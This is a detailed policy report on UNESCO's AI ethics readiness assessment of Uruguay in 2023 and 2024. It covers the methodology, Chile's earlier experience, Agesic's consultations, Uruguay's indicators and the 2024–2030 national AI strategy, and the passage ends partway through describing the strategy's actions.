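# UNESCO's AI readiness assessment of Uruguay

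## The UNESCO Recommendation and its readiness assessment

In 2023 Uruguay went through the Readiness Assessment Methodology (RAM), a procedure for examining how prepared a country is to handle artificial intelligence ethically. UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, designed the RAM and based it on the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence (the Recommendation), which its 193 member states adopted in November 2021. The final report on Uruguay (the RAM report) came out in October 2024. Over the same period Agesic, the government's digital agency, was replacing an AI strategy for public administration with one for the whole country, so it had an obvious use for the assessment.

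### What the member states agreed to

UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) contains four broad values, ten principles and eleven policy areas. Some of the principles are specific. For example, AI systems should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance, people should know when an algorithm has informed a decision about them, and humans should generally make life-and-death decisions.

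Most of the Recommendation's provisions for governments are in its policy areas, which include data, gender, labour and health. A state should give its public authorities a procedure for assessing the ethical impact of AI systems. It should also investigate and redress harms, let people see and erase their personal data, and have oversight bodies monitor the AI it acquires for policing, welfare or the courts. Legal responsibility must always rest with a person or an organisation, never with the AI system. UNESCO only encourages states to develop national AI strategies.

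States do not ratify the Recommendation as they would a treaty. Its preamble invites them to apply it "on a voluntary basis", through whatever laws or other measures their constitutions allow. Inter Press Service, in *UNESCO Member States Adopt Recommended Ethics for AI* (2021), noted that the member states include countries known to use AI for the kind of surveillance the text rejects. UNESCO answers such doubts by saying that the Recommendation, unlike other international instruments, comes with chapters on monitoring and two practical tools: the RAM, for examining a country, and the Ethical Impact Assessment, for examining a particular AI system.

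The RAM originates in paragraph 49 of the Recommendation. According to the paragraph, member states will be at different stages of scientific, technological, economic, educational, legal, regulatory, infrastructural, societal and cultural readiness, and readiness "is a dynamic status". UNESCO therefore undertook to develop a method to help "interested Member States" establish where they stand at a given moment. The paragraph sets no threshold for readiness, and the word "interested" means that participation is voluntary.

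### How the assessment works

UNESCO's secretariat drafted the method with a group of more than 20 experts and launched it in Prague in December 2022. The manual, UNESCO's *Readiness Assessment Methodology* (2023), contains the questionnaire, guidance for answering it and a model work plan. The questionnaire starts with five general questions, such as which ministry is in charge of AI, and is then divided into five dimensions. Four of these each combine two of the nine terms in paragraph 49, and the fifth covers the economy.

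| Dimension | Topics | Example of a quantitative indicator | Example of a qualitative indicator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | AI policy, data protection, data sharing, procurement, freedom of information, due process, online safety, public-sector skills | Score on an open-data index | Whether a data protection law exists |
| Social and cultural | Diversity, public trust, environment, health, culture | Gender gap in internet use | Whether a policy covers AI's environmental impact |
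| Scientific and educational | Research and innovation, education | AI publications per capita | Whether rules exist on training teachers in AI ethics |
| Economic | Labour market, company spending on AI, investment and output | Share of job advertisements that require AI skills | Whether the state has a strategy for AI's effect on jobs |
| Technical | Connectivity, standards, computing, official statistics | Data centres per capita | Whether the country takes part in setting AI standards |

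The mix of quantitative and qualitative indicators varies considerably between dimensions. The legal dimension has only two quantitative indicators, both scores from outside indices, while the economic dimension has only one qualitative indicator. Most of the numbers come from existing databases, such as those of the World Bank and the International Telecommunication Union. UNESCO fills in some of these numbers beforehand and lets the country correct them. If an international dataset doesn't cover a country, the team may use local figures, even if they are not fully comparable.

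The qualitative indicators tend to start with whether a law or policy exists or, if not, whether one is on the way. They then cover its name, where to find it, and whether anyone has assessed if it works, followed by more detailed questions. Counting the one about whether it works, there are eleven follow-up questions for a data protection law and ten for a national AI strategy. The topics for the strategy include the diversity of the drafting team, consultation, human rights, the implementation plan, the budget, the body in charge, and monitoring. Uruguay's government was rewriting its strategy, so the list could also serve as a drafting checklist.

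The RAM gives no overall score, and UNESCO states that the aim is not to rank countries, although it allows for comparing them on specific topics. However, several indicators are countries' ranks or scores on other organisations' indices.

The annex to the manual contains a model plan that UNESCO's field offices can adapt to the country and the budget. A country joins the assessment at its own request or after consultations with UNESCO. UNESCO then seeks high-level political support, so that government agencies will cooperate, and at the same time sets up a National Stakeholder Team. Ideally, the team includes a UNESCO specialist from the region, the country's UNESCO commission, the ministry responsible for AI or digital policy, other ministries, academics, civil society and the private sector.

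The team answers the questionnaire with a consultant. The manual is not quite consistent about who is in charge. In the main text, an independent consultant or research organisation conducts the assessment with the team's support, while in the annex the team leads and the consultant coordinates the members and consolidates their work. UNESCO's headquarters assigns a staff member to help, and an international expert on AI ethics can join if needed.

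The process begins with a launch event, where UNESCO trains the team and everyone agrees on a plan with milestones. Halfway through, the team may hold a workshop on what is still missing. It may also need its political sponsors' help again at that point to get data that ministries have been slow to provide. A wider group comments on the draft report at a concluding workshop, and UNESCO then publishes the final version on its online observatory. The report describes the country's position on each dimension and includes a roadmap that lists the institutions the country should build or strengthen. UNESCO draws up the roadmap in consultation with the government.

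### One question, followed through

In question 2.2.4.1, part of the legal dimension, UNESCO asks whether the country has laws or policies on the public procurement of AI systems, or of products and services with AI components, and if not, whether any are being prepared. The team has to elaborate on its answer, name the document and link to it, and UNESCO suggests starting with the World Bank's database on public procurement. UNESCO also asks whether anyone has assessed the efficacy of the rules, whether a public body must obtain special approval before it buys an AI system, and whether there is a list of certified vendors. If there is a list, the team must also report whether certification covers ethics as well as technology and whether it is mandatory.

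For example, UNESCO's *Chile Artificial Intelligence Readiness Assessment Report* (2023) states that Chile, the first country to complete the RAM, had no law governing the purchase of AI. The state purchasing body, ChileCompra, had issued model bidding terms for algorithm and AI projects in December 2022, but they were too new to have been evaluated. Buyers needed no special approval, and the consultants found no certification scheme or vendor list. The matching recommendation, in the report's chapter on regulation, is to promote ethical principles for AI through purchasing rules and standards.

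It is easy to see how the gap leads to the advice here, but the evidence is less consistent. The Chile report describes the bidding terms as a binding norm in one passage and a guideline in another, a difference that matters to companies bidding for contracts. Free-text answers make this kind of inconsistency easy to introduce, since nobody has to decide which description is correct in order to assign a score.

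### What Chile's experience shows about the limits

Foresight, a consultancy under contract to UNESCO, carried out the Chilean assessment with the science ministry. The ministry held discussions on six themes, including work, democracy and the environment, in June and July 2023. More than 200 people took part in six regions and more than 100 experts joined online. A committee of ministries met for the first time that August. *RAM Methodology*, an article from the Latin American AI index (Indice Latam), reports that the whole process took less than a year.

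Published criticism of the RAM is scarce, and some of the most candid comes from the people who applied it. Foresight Consulting (2024) drew seven lessons from Chile, including that governments may resist an assessment when they expect to do badly on some indicators. Chile cooperated because its science ministry already wanted to update the national AI policy and could use the results. In Paraguay, too, the initiative came from inside government. Two state bodies requested UNESCO's support in 2024, according to the digital-rights group TEDIC. Where an assessment depends on such a request, a government that wants to hide poor results can avoid one by not asking.

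Officials who cooperate with the assessment may overstate their use of AI. The consultants found it hard to get time and useful answers from busy officials one at a time, but in a group, and with no talk of evaluation, the same people became keen to describe their work on AI. Foresight's joking heading for this lesson is that policymakers are eager to share how they use AI "(even if they are not!)". This is a concern because much of the RAM's evidence is what ministries report about themselves, and the manual provides for no audit. The required links are a decent check on whether a law exists, but a much weaker check on what an agency does with it. The public consultations do not fully make up for this because, as Foresight concedes, participants usually select themselves and may not represent society at large.

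Missing data are another weakness. UNESCO accepts that a team may be unable to answer every question, and in Chile relevant data were lacking in the economic dimension. Some of the available data were old. UNESCO's launch notice for the Chile report used household internet figures from 2017 to illustrate the gap between urban and rural areas. Other indicators are fragile because of how they are defined. One is the number of "grandmasters" per capita on Kaggle, a data-science competition website. In a country of about three and a half million people, such as Uruguay, two or three individuals could change the result substantially. UNESCO argues that exposing such gaps is part of the assessment's purpose, because it encourages governments to collect the missing data. The recommendations to Chile include better statistics on the use of AI.

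Timing is another limitation of the RAM. UNESCO officially launched it two weeks after the release of ChatGPT, and the 2023 questionnaire has no question on generative AI. In Chile, participants in the discussions raised generative AI's effect on culture and the creative industries, and the country's report recommends a working group on AI and culture. To the concern that an assessment captures only one point in time, UNESCO responds that the process is cyclical, so a state can return for a new evaluation and track its progress on the roadmap. But the manual sets no interval between evaluations, and the state has to contact UNESCO to arrange one. In a submission to a UN commission, UNESCO (2025) reported that the RAM was under way in more than 70 countries and that a current project included synthesizing the completed assessments and refining the method.

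It is hard to separate the assessment's effect in Chile from what the government was doing anyway. On 2 May 2024 the government presented an updated AI policy and an AI bill, and UNESCO (2024) announced both as following its recommendations. But the policy update was in progress before the report appeared, and some of the report's advice was to do things Chile was already doing. For instance, it urged Chile to speed up a new data protection law when a bill to replace the 1999 act was already in its final stages in Congress. The assessment probably did more to shape and speed up existing plans than to start new ones. The AI bill has moved slowly since, and CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Chile*, a law firm's guide, describes AI-specific legislation as still under debate.

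### Uruguay's starting point

Uruguay, like Chile, already had an AI policy to revise. Agesic, the agency for electronic government and the information and knowledge society, wrote it. The agency is part of the Presidency and leads the country's AI policy. It also tracks how the rest of the state uses AI. For the *Relevamiento de casos de uso de aplicación de inteligencia artificial*, Agesic and the unit responsible for access to public information surveyed public bodies, intending to publish the cases in an AI observatory.

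A working group of Agesic staff developed the AI Strategy for Digital Government (the 2020 strategy). Its members had backgrounds in technology, law, sociology, medicine and other fields. They began by studying Canada and Italy, which had aimed their own strategies at public services. Uruguay's strategy also focuses on government, and its stated purpose is the responsible use of AI in public services and in the administration's internal processes. It includes companies, universities and civil society as partners and sources of knowledge, but does not aim to govern their own use of AI.

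Nine general principles apply:

- Purpose: AI should enhance human abilities and improve people's lives.
- General interest: state AI should promote inclusion and equity, and its builders should work to reduce unwanted bias.
- Human rights: every system must respect rights, individual freedoms and diversity.
- Transparency: the state should make algorithms, training data and tests available, and disclose which processes use AI.
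- Responsibility: an identifiable party must answer for what a system does.
- Ethics: human beings must resolve any ethical dilemmas.
- Added value: the state should use AI only where it improves a process.
- Privacy by design: developers must consider privacy from the start.
- Security: systems must meet basic information-security principles from the design stage.

Transparency is the most demanding of these, but the strategy later accepts that AI results can be opaque. It lets the administration decide how much opacity to tolerate and in which contexts, including when the administration uses proprietary products.

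The Government of Uruguay's *IA Strategy* (official English version) groups eight objectives under four pillars. The first, governance, calls for a map of the people and organisations involved in AI in Uruguay, a model of who decides what, an observatory, and a "maturity model" for tracking the administration's progress. The second, capacity building, sets the strategy's only numerical target, which is to provide training for 100% of central government bodies. The third, responsible use, covers technical guides, standards for auditing decision-making algorithms, and pilot projects in strategic sectors. The fourth, digital citizenship, covers public awareness and trust.

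Agesic's strategy does well on ethics and human rights when measured against the RAM's ten questions on national strategies, which did not exist when it was written. The strategy has no budget or timetable, and none of its objectives deals with labour, gender or the environment, each of which has its own policy area in the Recommendation. Agesic began consultations on a broader successor in June 2023, and the Government of Uruguay listed UNESCO's RAM consultant, Carolina Aguerre, among the participants in the 30 June roundtable.

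## How Uruguay carried out the assessment, 2023 to 2024

Uruguay belongs to UNESCO, whose member states adopted the Recommendation in 2021, yet in 2023 Agesic announced that the country "adheres" to it. The announcement appears in Agesic's *Reunión #1* (2023), slides for a meeting of public-sector AI staff on 22 June. The slides also mention a technical cooperation agreement with UNESCO and CAF, the Development Bank of Latin America and the Caribbean, to revise the 2020 strategy. They date that agreement to March but give no date or signatory for the adherence.

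Because the Recommendation is not a treaty, this later step was most likely a political commitment to start applying it. Agesic's officials used it that way. On 30 June, Virginia Pardo, who runs the agency's information society division, described it as one of the signals Uruguay was sending about its AI policy, along with CAF's support and the openness of the process. Agesic's executive director, Hebert Paguas, listed it in *Desafíos y nuevas estrategias para una sociedad digital resiliente* (October 2023) alongside Uruguay's observer role in the Council of Europe's AI convention.

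### Two processes with the same partners

UNESCO and CAF were already working together on AI ethics. In May 2022, CAF announced that the two had signed a letter of intent to implement the Recommendation in Latin America and the Caribbean and would support a regional council of governments (CAF, 2022). In Uruguay, UNESCO was then responsible for the RAM and, together with CAF, advised Agesic on the new strategy.

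Carolina Aguerre was a UNESCO consultant whose role was to support the application of the RAM in Uruguay. Agesic led the strategy revision and was the state's main body for AI policy, so the assessment partly examined Agesic's own work. UNESCO's regional office took part in the revision. Eleonora Lamm, its head of social and human sciences, spoke at the opening of the consultations, and its staff helped run the discussion groups.

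CAF's contribution was to the strategy. Its staff planned the process with Agesic and UNESCO, moderated a roundtable of experts and helped with the other discussions. According to Agesic's slides, CAF also took part in every stage, from the initial diagnosis to the drafting.

Under the plan, the three organisations would compare other countries' policies, interview people in the field and carry out a diagnosis under a "UNESCO–CAF framework" from April to June 2023. The RAM would fit into this stage, although its name does not appear in the slides. Consultation meetings (the dialogue tables) and an online platform would follow until August, and drafts of an AI strategy and a separate data strategy were due by October. After an online public consultation, the government would approve and publish both strategies by April 2024.

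The work took longer than planned. Agesic was still holding dialogue tables in October 2023, when it was due to be finishing the drafts, and it held another in May 2024, after the scheduled approval date.

### Who came to the dialogue tables

| Date | Participants | Format |
|---|---|---|
| 28 June and 6 July 2023 | Public bodies, companies, universities and civil society | Six groups on each day |
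| 30 June 2023 | Eleven invited experts and officials, including Aguerre | One roundtable |
| 22 August 2023 | Agesic's AI community, mostly public bodies | Four groups |
| 31 August 2023 | Five universities | One discussion |
| 5 September 2023 | Mujeres IT, a collective of women in technology | Four groups |
| 3 October 2023 | Mostly technology companies | Two groups |
| 14 May 2024 | Creative industries, including the audiovisual sector | Five groups |

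Agesic also consulted entrepreneurs, in a separate *Mesa de diálogo* (2023).

The June and July sessions were the broadest. According to Agesic's *Mesa de diálogo "Inteligencia Artificial"* (2023), participants spent the first day giving their views on the 2020 strategy and identifying problems and opportunities. On the second day, each group took a theme, such as data, training, or human rights and ethics, and tried to agree on priorities. Agesic let speakers check the notes and recorded comments under their names, so readers of the reports can see who wanted what.

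State bodies were heavily represented. The state insurance bank sent 16 people over the two days and Agesic sent 15, while each civil society organisation sent one or two. At the experts' roundtable on 30 June, five of the eleven participants worked at Agesic. Aguerre attended, but the summary of the discussion in Agesic's *Mesa de referentes calificados* (2023) contains no comments from the consultant.

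### What participants disagreed about

Some of the strongest criticism of the 2020 strategy came from public employees. Valeria Colombo of Agesic objected that the strategy took AI's benefits for granted but treated the risks as potential, and she wanted the new version to cover environmental sustainability. An official from the national employment and training institute found it too general. Ana Tuduri of Data Uruguay, a civil society organisation, asked for measurable objectives, someone responsible for each measure, and openness about how the state finances its AI tools. The RAM's questions on national strategies cover many of the same topics, including budgets, responsibility and monitoring.

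Javier Barreiro, a former technology director of Agesic who had promoted the 2020 strategy, recalled that its drafters had considered extending it beyond government. They decided against it because of the complexity and the limits of Agesic's remit. He now supported a broader scope for the new strategy, but pointed out that the government would first have to review Agesic's powers and functions. He considered governance the unfinished part of the existing strategy.

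Participants disagreed more directly about data. Ana Erosa of the state insurance bank wanted freedom to use data as needed, and a colleague complained that strict regulation put the bank at a disadvantage against international competitors. In the same group, Marcos Israel Cúneo of the national human rights institution argued that public bodies should combine their data only when it was indispensable, and that a human should supervise any decision that might violate someone's rights. Both positions have some basis in the 2020 strategy, which promotes AI in public services as well as privacy by design.

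Opinions on regulation did not split simply between the state and business. On 30 June, Juan Pablo Pignataro of Antel, the state telecommunications company, argued that a public company with competitors should not face tighter limits than a private one. Pignataro preferred to judge AI by its use, as the European approach does, rather than by whether an algorithm was transparent. Agustina Pérez Comenale, a lawyer who advises software companies, thought regulation should also apply to the private sector, but that companies would find it hard to disclose how their systems worked while Uruguay's intellectual property rules lagged behind.

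Businesspeople at the October meeting asked for more oversight. In Agesic's *Mesa de diálogo Sector privado TI* (2023), Adolfo Vacarezza of the technology company IWTG said the state cannot rely on companies' goodwill and must exercise control. He suggested that public money might pay for audits. A colleague thought companies with sensitive information should be ready to accept government audits. Ivanna Rocha of the e-commerce chamber proposed testing regulations with start-ups in controlled settings before applying them more widely.

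The creative industries were more divided about what national rules could achieve. The session in May 2024 included the national film agency and organisations of directors, screenwriters and audiovisual producers. In Agesic's *Ágora de las industrias creativas* (2024), Maxi Suárez of the authors' association AGADU argues that authors should be able to decide whether AI developers may train on their works, and that there should be a way to establish how much of a work AI produced. Lys Gainza, who coordinates the culture ministry's creative industries department, warned that Uruguay could lose advantages if it regulated too much on its own. Javier Mazza of the Catholic University expected local regulation to have very little effect, because the important decisions would be international. One group said the state could act alone by changing the rules of national prizes and grants so that applicants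 declare their use of AI.

The shortage of skilled people was less disputed. University representatives in Agesic's *Mesa de referentes de la Academia* (2023) agreed that Uruguay trained too few specialists and struggled to keep them. They reported that the University of the Republic's engineering faculty enrolled 1,200 students and lost 60% of them in the first semester. In June, Aiala Rosá, who leads the university's language-processing group, had roughly estimated 900 entrants and 100 graduates. The exact figures are uncertain, but the problem clearly goes beyond a lack of AI courses.

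The universities discussed a national AI centre that would bring academics and companies together for research instead of consultancy. They were not optimistic about competing with private laboratories, and the notes include the phrase "a lost battle even if you put money in". In October, Vacarezza complained about public innovation funding, saying that nobody could carry out a real project with $50,000. He suggested funding fewer, larger projects.

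### Ethics, and the link to the RAM

Public-sector staff had relatively little to propose on ethics. On 22 August, Agesic asked four groups to propose actions on six themes and then sort those actions into short, medium and long term. Agesic's *Aportes de la Comunidad IA* (2023) lists nothing from two of the groups under human rights and ethics. A third group suggested strengthening knowledge of ethics, and the fourth wanted a strategy centred on human rights but did not say what that would require. The format may partly explain this, since the two groups with no proposals on ethics had none on technology either.

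Members of one of those groups thought that AI regulation might already exist without their knowing about it, and asked for a practical guide to the current rules. This comment is more worrying for an assessment like the RAM, which relies heavily on public bodies' own answers. A consultant would have to check those answers against the law.

The women's technology collective had more specific ideas about ethics. In Agesic's *Mesa de diálogo Colectivo Mujeres IT* (2023), participants proposed a national seal that would let the state set and audit standards for responsible AI. They also wanted people to be able to deal with a human when a service becomes automated, and chatbot answers to work with assistive technology. Barreiro had suggested a similar seal in June to set Uruguay apart from other countries. Pignataro supported the idea as long as compliance did not hold back innovation.

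UNESCO's staff helped run some of these meetings, but Agesic presented them as part of the strategy revision, and the introductions to its reports do not mention the RAM. The meetings may therefore not have been consultations for the RAM. The August report was for the technical teams of Agesic, CAF and UNESCO, so UNESCO had access to the material, but that does not show that Aguerre used it to answer the questionnaire.

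Agesic also keeps the two apart on its website. *Inteligencia Artificial y Datos* lists the RAM report among international frameworks, next to the OECD's recommendations, and has a separate entry for the dialogue tables. Agesic's *Estrategia Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial del Uruguay 2024-2030* reports more than 300 contributors, from over 40 state institutions, 45 private organisations and 11 civil society groups. That figure therefore refers to contributors to the strategy, not participants in the RAM.

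### The report and the Montevideo summit

The RAM report came out in October 2024, at least 15 months after Aguerre began working on the assessment. Chile had finished in less than a year. Indice Latam had listed Uruguay, the Dominican Republic and Cuba as the next countries in the region due to publish, out of 14 using the method.

On 3 and 4 October, Agesic, UNESCO and CAF held the second summit of Latin American and Caribbean ministers on AI ethics in Montevideo, a year after the first summit in Santiago. The OECD lists 15 participating countries and territories, including Brazil, Mexico, Chile and Colombia. The summit's final text does not mention Uruguay's RAM report, although the timing and the organisers make a connection plausible.

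In the preamble to that text, the *Declaration of Montevideo* (2024), the ministers highlighted the RAM's usefulness for understanding how far countries had got in implementing the Recommendation. They also expressed interest in applying it in every country of Latin America and the Caribbean to produce a regional diagnosis. This was a considerable endorsement for UNESCO, but the decisions that follow the preamble do not require anyone to carry out an assessment. The preamble also stresses each country's power to set its own policies.

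The decisions are mainly about regional cooperation. The ministers approved a roadmap with five priority areas:

- governance and regulation
- talent and the future of work
- protection of vulnerable groups
- environment, sustainability and climate change
- infrastructure

They also made the summit an annual event and the regional working group a permanent forum. Uruguay took over from Chile as the group's leader, and so as coordinator of the regional programme, in the same month that it received UNESCO's assessment of its readiness. UNESCO and CAF offered to continue supporting the group as its technical secretariat.

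The ministers' text shares the name Montevideo Declaration with a statement that Latin American AI researchers issued in March 2023. The researchers' declaration expressed the views of its signatories and did not commit any government. The 2024 declaration, issued by ministers and senior officials, is the one that endorses the RAM.

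## What the assessment found and recommended

The RAM report was not accessible, so the evidence below comes from other sources, and none of it is a UNESCO finding or recommendation.

The best substitute is the country profile in Agesic's national strategy, which covers many of the topics in the RAM. Most of its figures are from 2022 to 2024, so UNESCO's consultant may well have used some of them. But Agesic wrote the profile to introduce its own policy, and many of the indicators it chose are rankings in which Uruguay does well.

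### Legal: strong on personal data, thin on AI

Uruguay's data protection law, Law 18.331 of August 2008, long predates its AI policy and covers both public bodies and companies. It has seven principles: legality, accuracy, purpose, prior informed consent, security, confidentiality and responsibility. Organisations must register their databases and report security breaches. Agesic also expects organisations that build or use AI to assess the impact on personal data, appoint data protection officers and design systems with privacy in mind.

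The legislature amended the law in October 2022, through Article 63 of Law 20.075, to let the data protection regulator, the URCDP, set the criteria and procedures that organisations must follow in certain kinds of automated processing of personal data. This is probably the amendment most relevant to AI, but it contains no detailed rules itself, so how much it protects people depends on how the regulator uses this power.

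A data protection law also leaves out AI systems that don't use personal data. Agesic's examples of AI in Uruguay include systems that detect weeds, optimise irrigation and manage energy production. A serious error in one of these could ruin a crop or interrupt the power supply without involving any personal data.

The other important law for government AI is Law 18.381 of October 2008, on access to public information. Agesic holds that public bodies must provide information under this law when they use AI to deliver services or support decisions. In separate recommendations on algorithmic transparency, Agesic distinguishes between access to information about how a system operates and whether people can understand that information. The law helps mainly with access. For example, an agency could release pages of technical documentation that don't help a person understand why it refused their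 benefit claim.

Uruguay had far fewer rules written specifically for AI. In a 2025 presentation, Agesic's Maximiliano Maneiro listed two provisions of Law 20.212 of November 2023. Article 74 assigned Agesic to design a national AI strategy for the public and private sectors, and Article 75 concerns controlled environments for testing. Neither article sets general requirements for AI systems.

Article 74 also led to a report by Agesic that is easy to confuse with UNESCO's. In June 2024, four months before the RAM report came out, Agesic sent the legislature recommendations for regulating AI, covering institutions and governance, ethics and human rights, and responsible innovation. It prepared them with other public bodies and with contributions from academics and civil society. Binding rules were slow to follow, even for the state's own systems. In late November 2026, President Yamandú Orsi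 was only preparing to sign a decree on AI in public administration, according to Magni (2026), in *Orsi firmará decreto para regular uso de la inteligencia artificial*.

### Social and cultural: most people are online

Internet access is one of Uruguay's clearest strengths. According to the profile, 91% of households have access. In a 2022 survey, 90% of people aged 14 and over used the internet, and 83% used it daily, though it is unclear whether the second figure is a share of users or of the whole age group. Agesic describes the gaps by age, gender and socioeconomic level as very small.

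That claim is hard to accept for age. The same profile puts internet use among people under 50 at 100%, so nearly everyone offline must have been 50 or older. If people in that age group are about two-fifths of the population aged 14 and over, roughly a quarter of them did not use the internet. This matters for a government that wants to use AI in public services, because older people rely heavily on pensions and health care.

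Household connections also vary in quality. While 91% of households had some form of internet access, only 72% had fixed broadband. The other 19% presumably relied on mobile connections, which are good enough for messaging but can be slow or expensive for heavier use.

The profile has far less on the other social and cultural topics in the RAM. It contains no figures on public trust in AI, women's share of AI jobs or AI's effects on culture. It also doesn't give the energy or water use of Google's data centre, which Agesic presents as a sign that the country is attractive to investors. Internet statistics can't show whether Uruguay had good policies on any of these subjects.

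The Global Index on Responsible AI, an outside measure from the Global Center on AI Governance, is closer to what the RAM assesses. It covers human rights, governance and capacities, and counts the work of companies, universities and civil society as well as government frameworks and actions. It ranked Uruguay 19th in the world and second in South America. The ranking is encouraging, although a country can score well for commitments and initiatives before anyone knows whether they work.

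### Scientific and educational: an early start in schools

Ceibal, Uruguay's state centre for technology in education, has offered computational thinking in the last three grades of public primary school since 2017. In 2022, before ChatGPT was widely used, it added projects on how AI works and what its limits are. It published a framework for teaching AI in 2023. By 2024 the programme reached 74% of pupils in those three grades. That coverage is impressive, but the figure measures participation rather than learning, and it excludes secondary schools.

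Universities had also started to offer specialised programmes. The ones that Agesic highlighted in 2024 were:

- first degrees at the Technological University (UTEC), the Catholic University and the University of Montevideo
- diplomas at ORT University and the Universidad de la Empresa
- a master's in applied data science at the University of the Republic

The list includes no doctorate. New degrees also take years to produce graduates, and they don't address the high dropout rate in engineering that university representatives described to Agesic in 2023.

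The University of the Republic launched CICADA, an interdisciplinary centre for data science and machine learning, in 2021. Its projects range from genomics and medical imaging to ecology and language processing. This breadth is useful in a small country, where few fields could support their own AI centre. The profile gives no AI-specific figures for publications, researchers or research funding. A later collection of country case studies, the International Science Council's *Preparing National Research Ecosystems for AI* (2026), includes a contribution on Uruguay by Lorena Etcheverry and Guillermo Moncecchi.

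### Economic: software exports and a puzzling figure

Uruguay has a large software industry for its size, and Agesic calls the country the region's biggest software exporter per head. In the World Intellectual Property Organization's 2023 Global Innovation Index, information and communication services made up 7.9% of Uruguay's total trade, the seventh-highest share in the world. High-technology exports made up only 0.8%, which put it 75th. The country is strong in selling programming and related services, so it has many people who could work with AI, but its companies don't necessarily develop AI themselves.

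The profile gives two totals for technology exports: US$1,816 million for 2022 and US$1,172 million for 2023. The second is 35% lower, but this is not evidence of a decline, because the profile defines neither total and their sources may well count different companies or services. The 2022 figure is from a study by CUTI, the industry's chamber, and the 2023 figure is from the annual trade report of Uruguay XXI, the export promotion agency.

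CUTI's figure indicates how much the industry depends on customers abroad. Exports were 65% of its revenue in 2022, which implies total revenue of about US$2.8 billion, and the United States was the main market. Software development made up 70% of the sector's activity and 80% of its exports. AI tools that write code could make these companies more productive, but they could also reduce what foreign clients are willing to pay for. The RAM covers whether a state has a strategy for AI's effect on jobs, which in Uruguay include those in one of its most successful industries.

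Public investment was modest. The national research and innovation agency, ANII, had US$48 million to promote innovation across all fields in 2023, or about US$14 per inhabitant. Microsoft also supported AI in the country. Its AI laboratory in Montevideo, the company's first in Latin America, had worked with LATU, Uruguay's technological laboratory, to help more than 70 Uruguayan start-ups develop or expand their products. This is an advantage for a small country, but it means that part of the support for start-ups depends on a foreign company that can change its priorities.

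### Technical: good connections, limited computing

Uruguay ranked second in Latin America and the Caribbean, and 43rd of 169 countries worldwide, in the International Telecommunication Union's index of digital development. All its schools were connected to the internet, 90% of them at high speed.

Computing power is a weaker point. The national supercomputing centre, ClusterUY, has operated since 2018 and supports AI research. Agesic says it has more than 2,240 processor cores and 100,352 cores in graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computation. Nvidia's P100, a data-centre GPU from 2016, has 3,584 cores, so 28 of them would account for the GPU total. A cluster of that size is useful for research and for training small models, but it is far too small to train a large language model.

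Agesic acknowledges the problem in the strategy's introduction, which describes obtaining the infrastructure and skills for AI as a major challenge given the size of the economy and the national budget. Google's data centre in the country does not necessarily give local researchers computing they can afford.

Data may be a bigger constraint than connectivity. ILIA's *Ficha Uruguay* (2024), the country sheet of the Latin American AI Index, gave Uruguay 50.77 for data in both 2023 and 2024, while its infrastructure score rose. Agesic was preparing a national data strategy alongside the AI strategy, which suggests that it also thought the country's work on data was incomplete.

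### How the regional index compares

The Latin American AI Index (ILIA), led by Chile's national AI centre, is the closest independent check on what the RAM covers. Uruguay came third in both years, behind Chile and Brazil in 2024. Its position changed considerably within the index.

| Area | 2023 score | 2024 score | Regional position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enabling factors | 53.82 | 60.70 | 3rd to 2nd |
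| – Infrastructure | 58.59 | 65.27 | |
| – Data | 50.77 | 50.77 | |
| – Human talent | 52.10 | 62.11 | |
| Research, adoption and development | 75.95 | 66.68 | 1st to 3rd |
| – Research | 74.82 | 54.39 | |
| – Innovation and development | 83.60 | 80.98 | |
| – Adoption | 69.43 | 68.78 | |
| Governance | 35.19 | 69.43 | 8th to 3rd |
| – Vision and institutions | 55.56 | 75.00 | |
| – International links | 0 | 50.00 | |
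| – Regulation | 50.00 | 73.10 | |

Governance improved most, which reflects real events between the two editions, when Uruguay passed Article 74 and endorsed the OECD's AI recommendation, and Agesic was holding its consultations. But these are mostly laws, commitments and plans, which a government can produce much faster than it can train researchers or build computing capacity. Uruguay can also score high on regulation despite its shortage of AI-specific rules, because a country may get credit for general laws such as the one on data protection.

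The 20-point drop in research is harder to explain. A country's research community rarely weakens that much in a year, so part of the drop may come from changes in the index or in the countries it compares. A regional study in October 2026 again listed research among Uruguay's strengths, along with connectivity. Barrios (2026), in *Uruguay integra el grupo de países pioneros en IA*, reported that the country scored 67 points, ranked third behind Chile and Brazil, and had the region's highest rate of AI adoption among companies.

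Uruguay does less well in global rankings than in regional ones, except in digital government. It came 25th of 193 countries in the UN's 2024 index of digital government and first in Latin America. That index covers online services, telecommunications, human capital and public participation, which are useful foundations for AI in the state, but it doesn't measure whether the state uses AI well. The Network Readiness Index assesses how economies use information technology more generally. Its *Uruguay* (2025) ranks the country 48th of 127, with technology the area most in need of improvement.

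## From the recommendations to the national strategy and its execution

### A mandate that arrived midway

Agesic had been consulting on a new AI strategy for five months when the legislature required it to write one. Under Article 74 of Law 20.212, dated 6 November 2023, the strategy had to be "based on international standards", align with the national data strategy and include the principles of the data protection law.

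The article partly resolved Javier Barreiro's objection that the government would have to review Agesic's powers before the agency could look beyond public administration, because it allowed Agesic to write policy that covered companies. Supervising companies is a separate power, and Agesic still lists changes to public bodies' powers among the strategy's future tasks.

Under the same article, Agesic created a strategic committee of public bodies for AI and data, and coordinated the revision with it. Agesic's June 2024 recommendations to the legislature on regulating AI settled few questions. The strategy, which Agesic finished at least five months later, has twelve actions on regulation, including one to identify gaps in existing law and another to assess how AI affects intellectual property and civil liability.

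The draft strategy was open for public comment from 16 September to 21 October 2024. Seventeen organisations and individuals responded, compared with the 300 people who had come to the dialogue tables. They sent 28 proposals, which Agesic divided into 78 separate contributions. Agesic accepted 63% of these at least in part and deferred some others to a later roadmap.

It is unclear when the strategy took effect, or by what act. Agesic's account of the process ends with "approval and publication" but doesn't date that stage. The strategy mentions a regional digital agenda that governments approved in November 2024, so Agesic can't have finished it before then. On 9 July 2025, Uruguay's contact point added the strategy to the OECD's policy database as *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2024–2030* (2025). President Orsi's government had taken office that March, so it was presenting its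 predecessor's strategy as current policy.

### Seventy actions and no new legal duties

The strategy has three axes, which divide into 12 lines and 70 actions:

- **Governance:** institutions, regulation and international cooperation.
- **Capacities:** infrastructure, data, cybersecurity and talent.
- **Sustainable development:** the economy, research, society, public management and employment.

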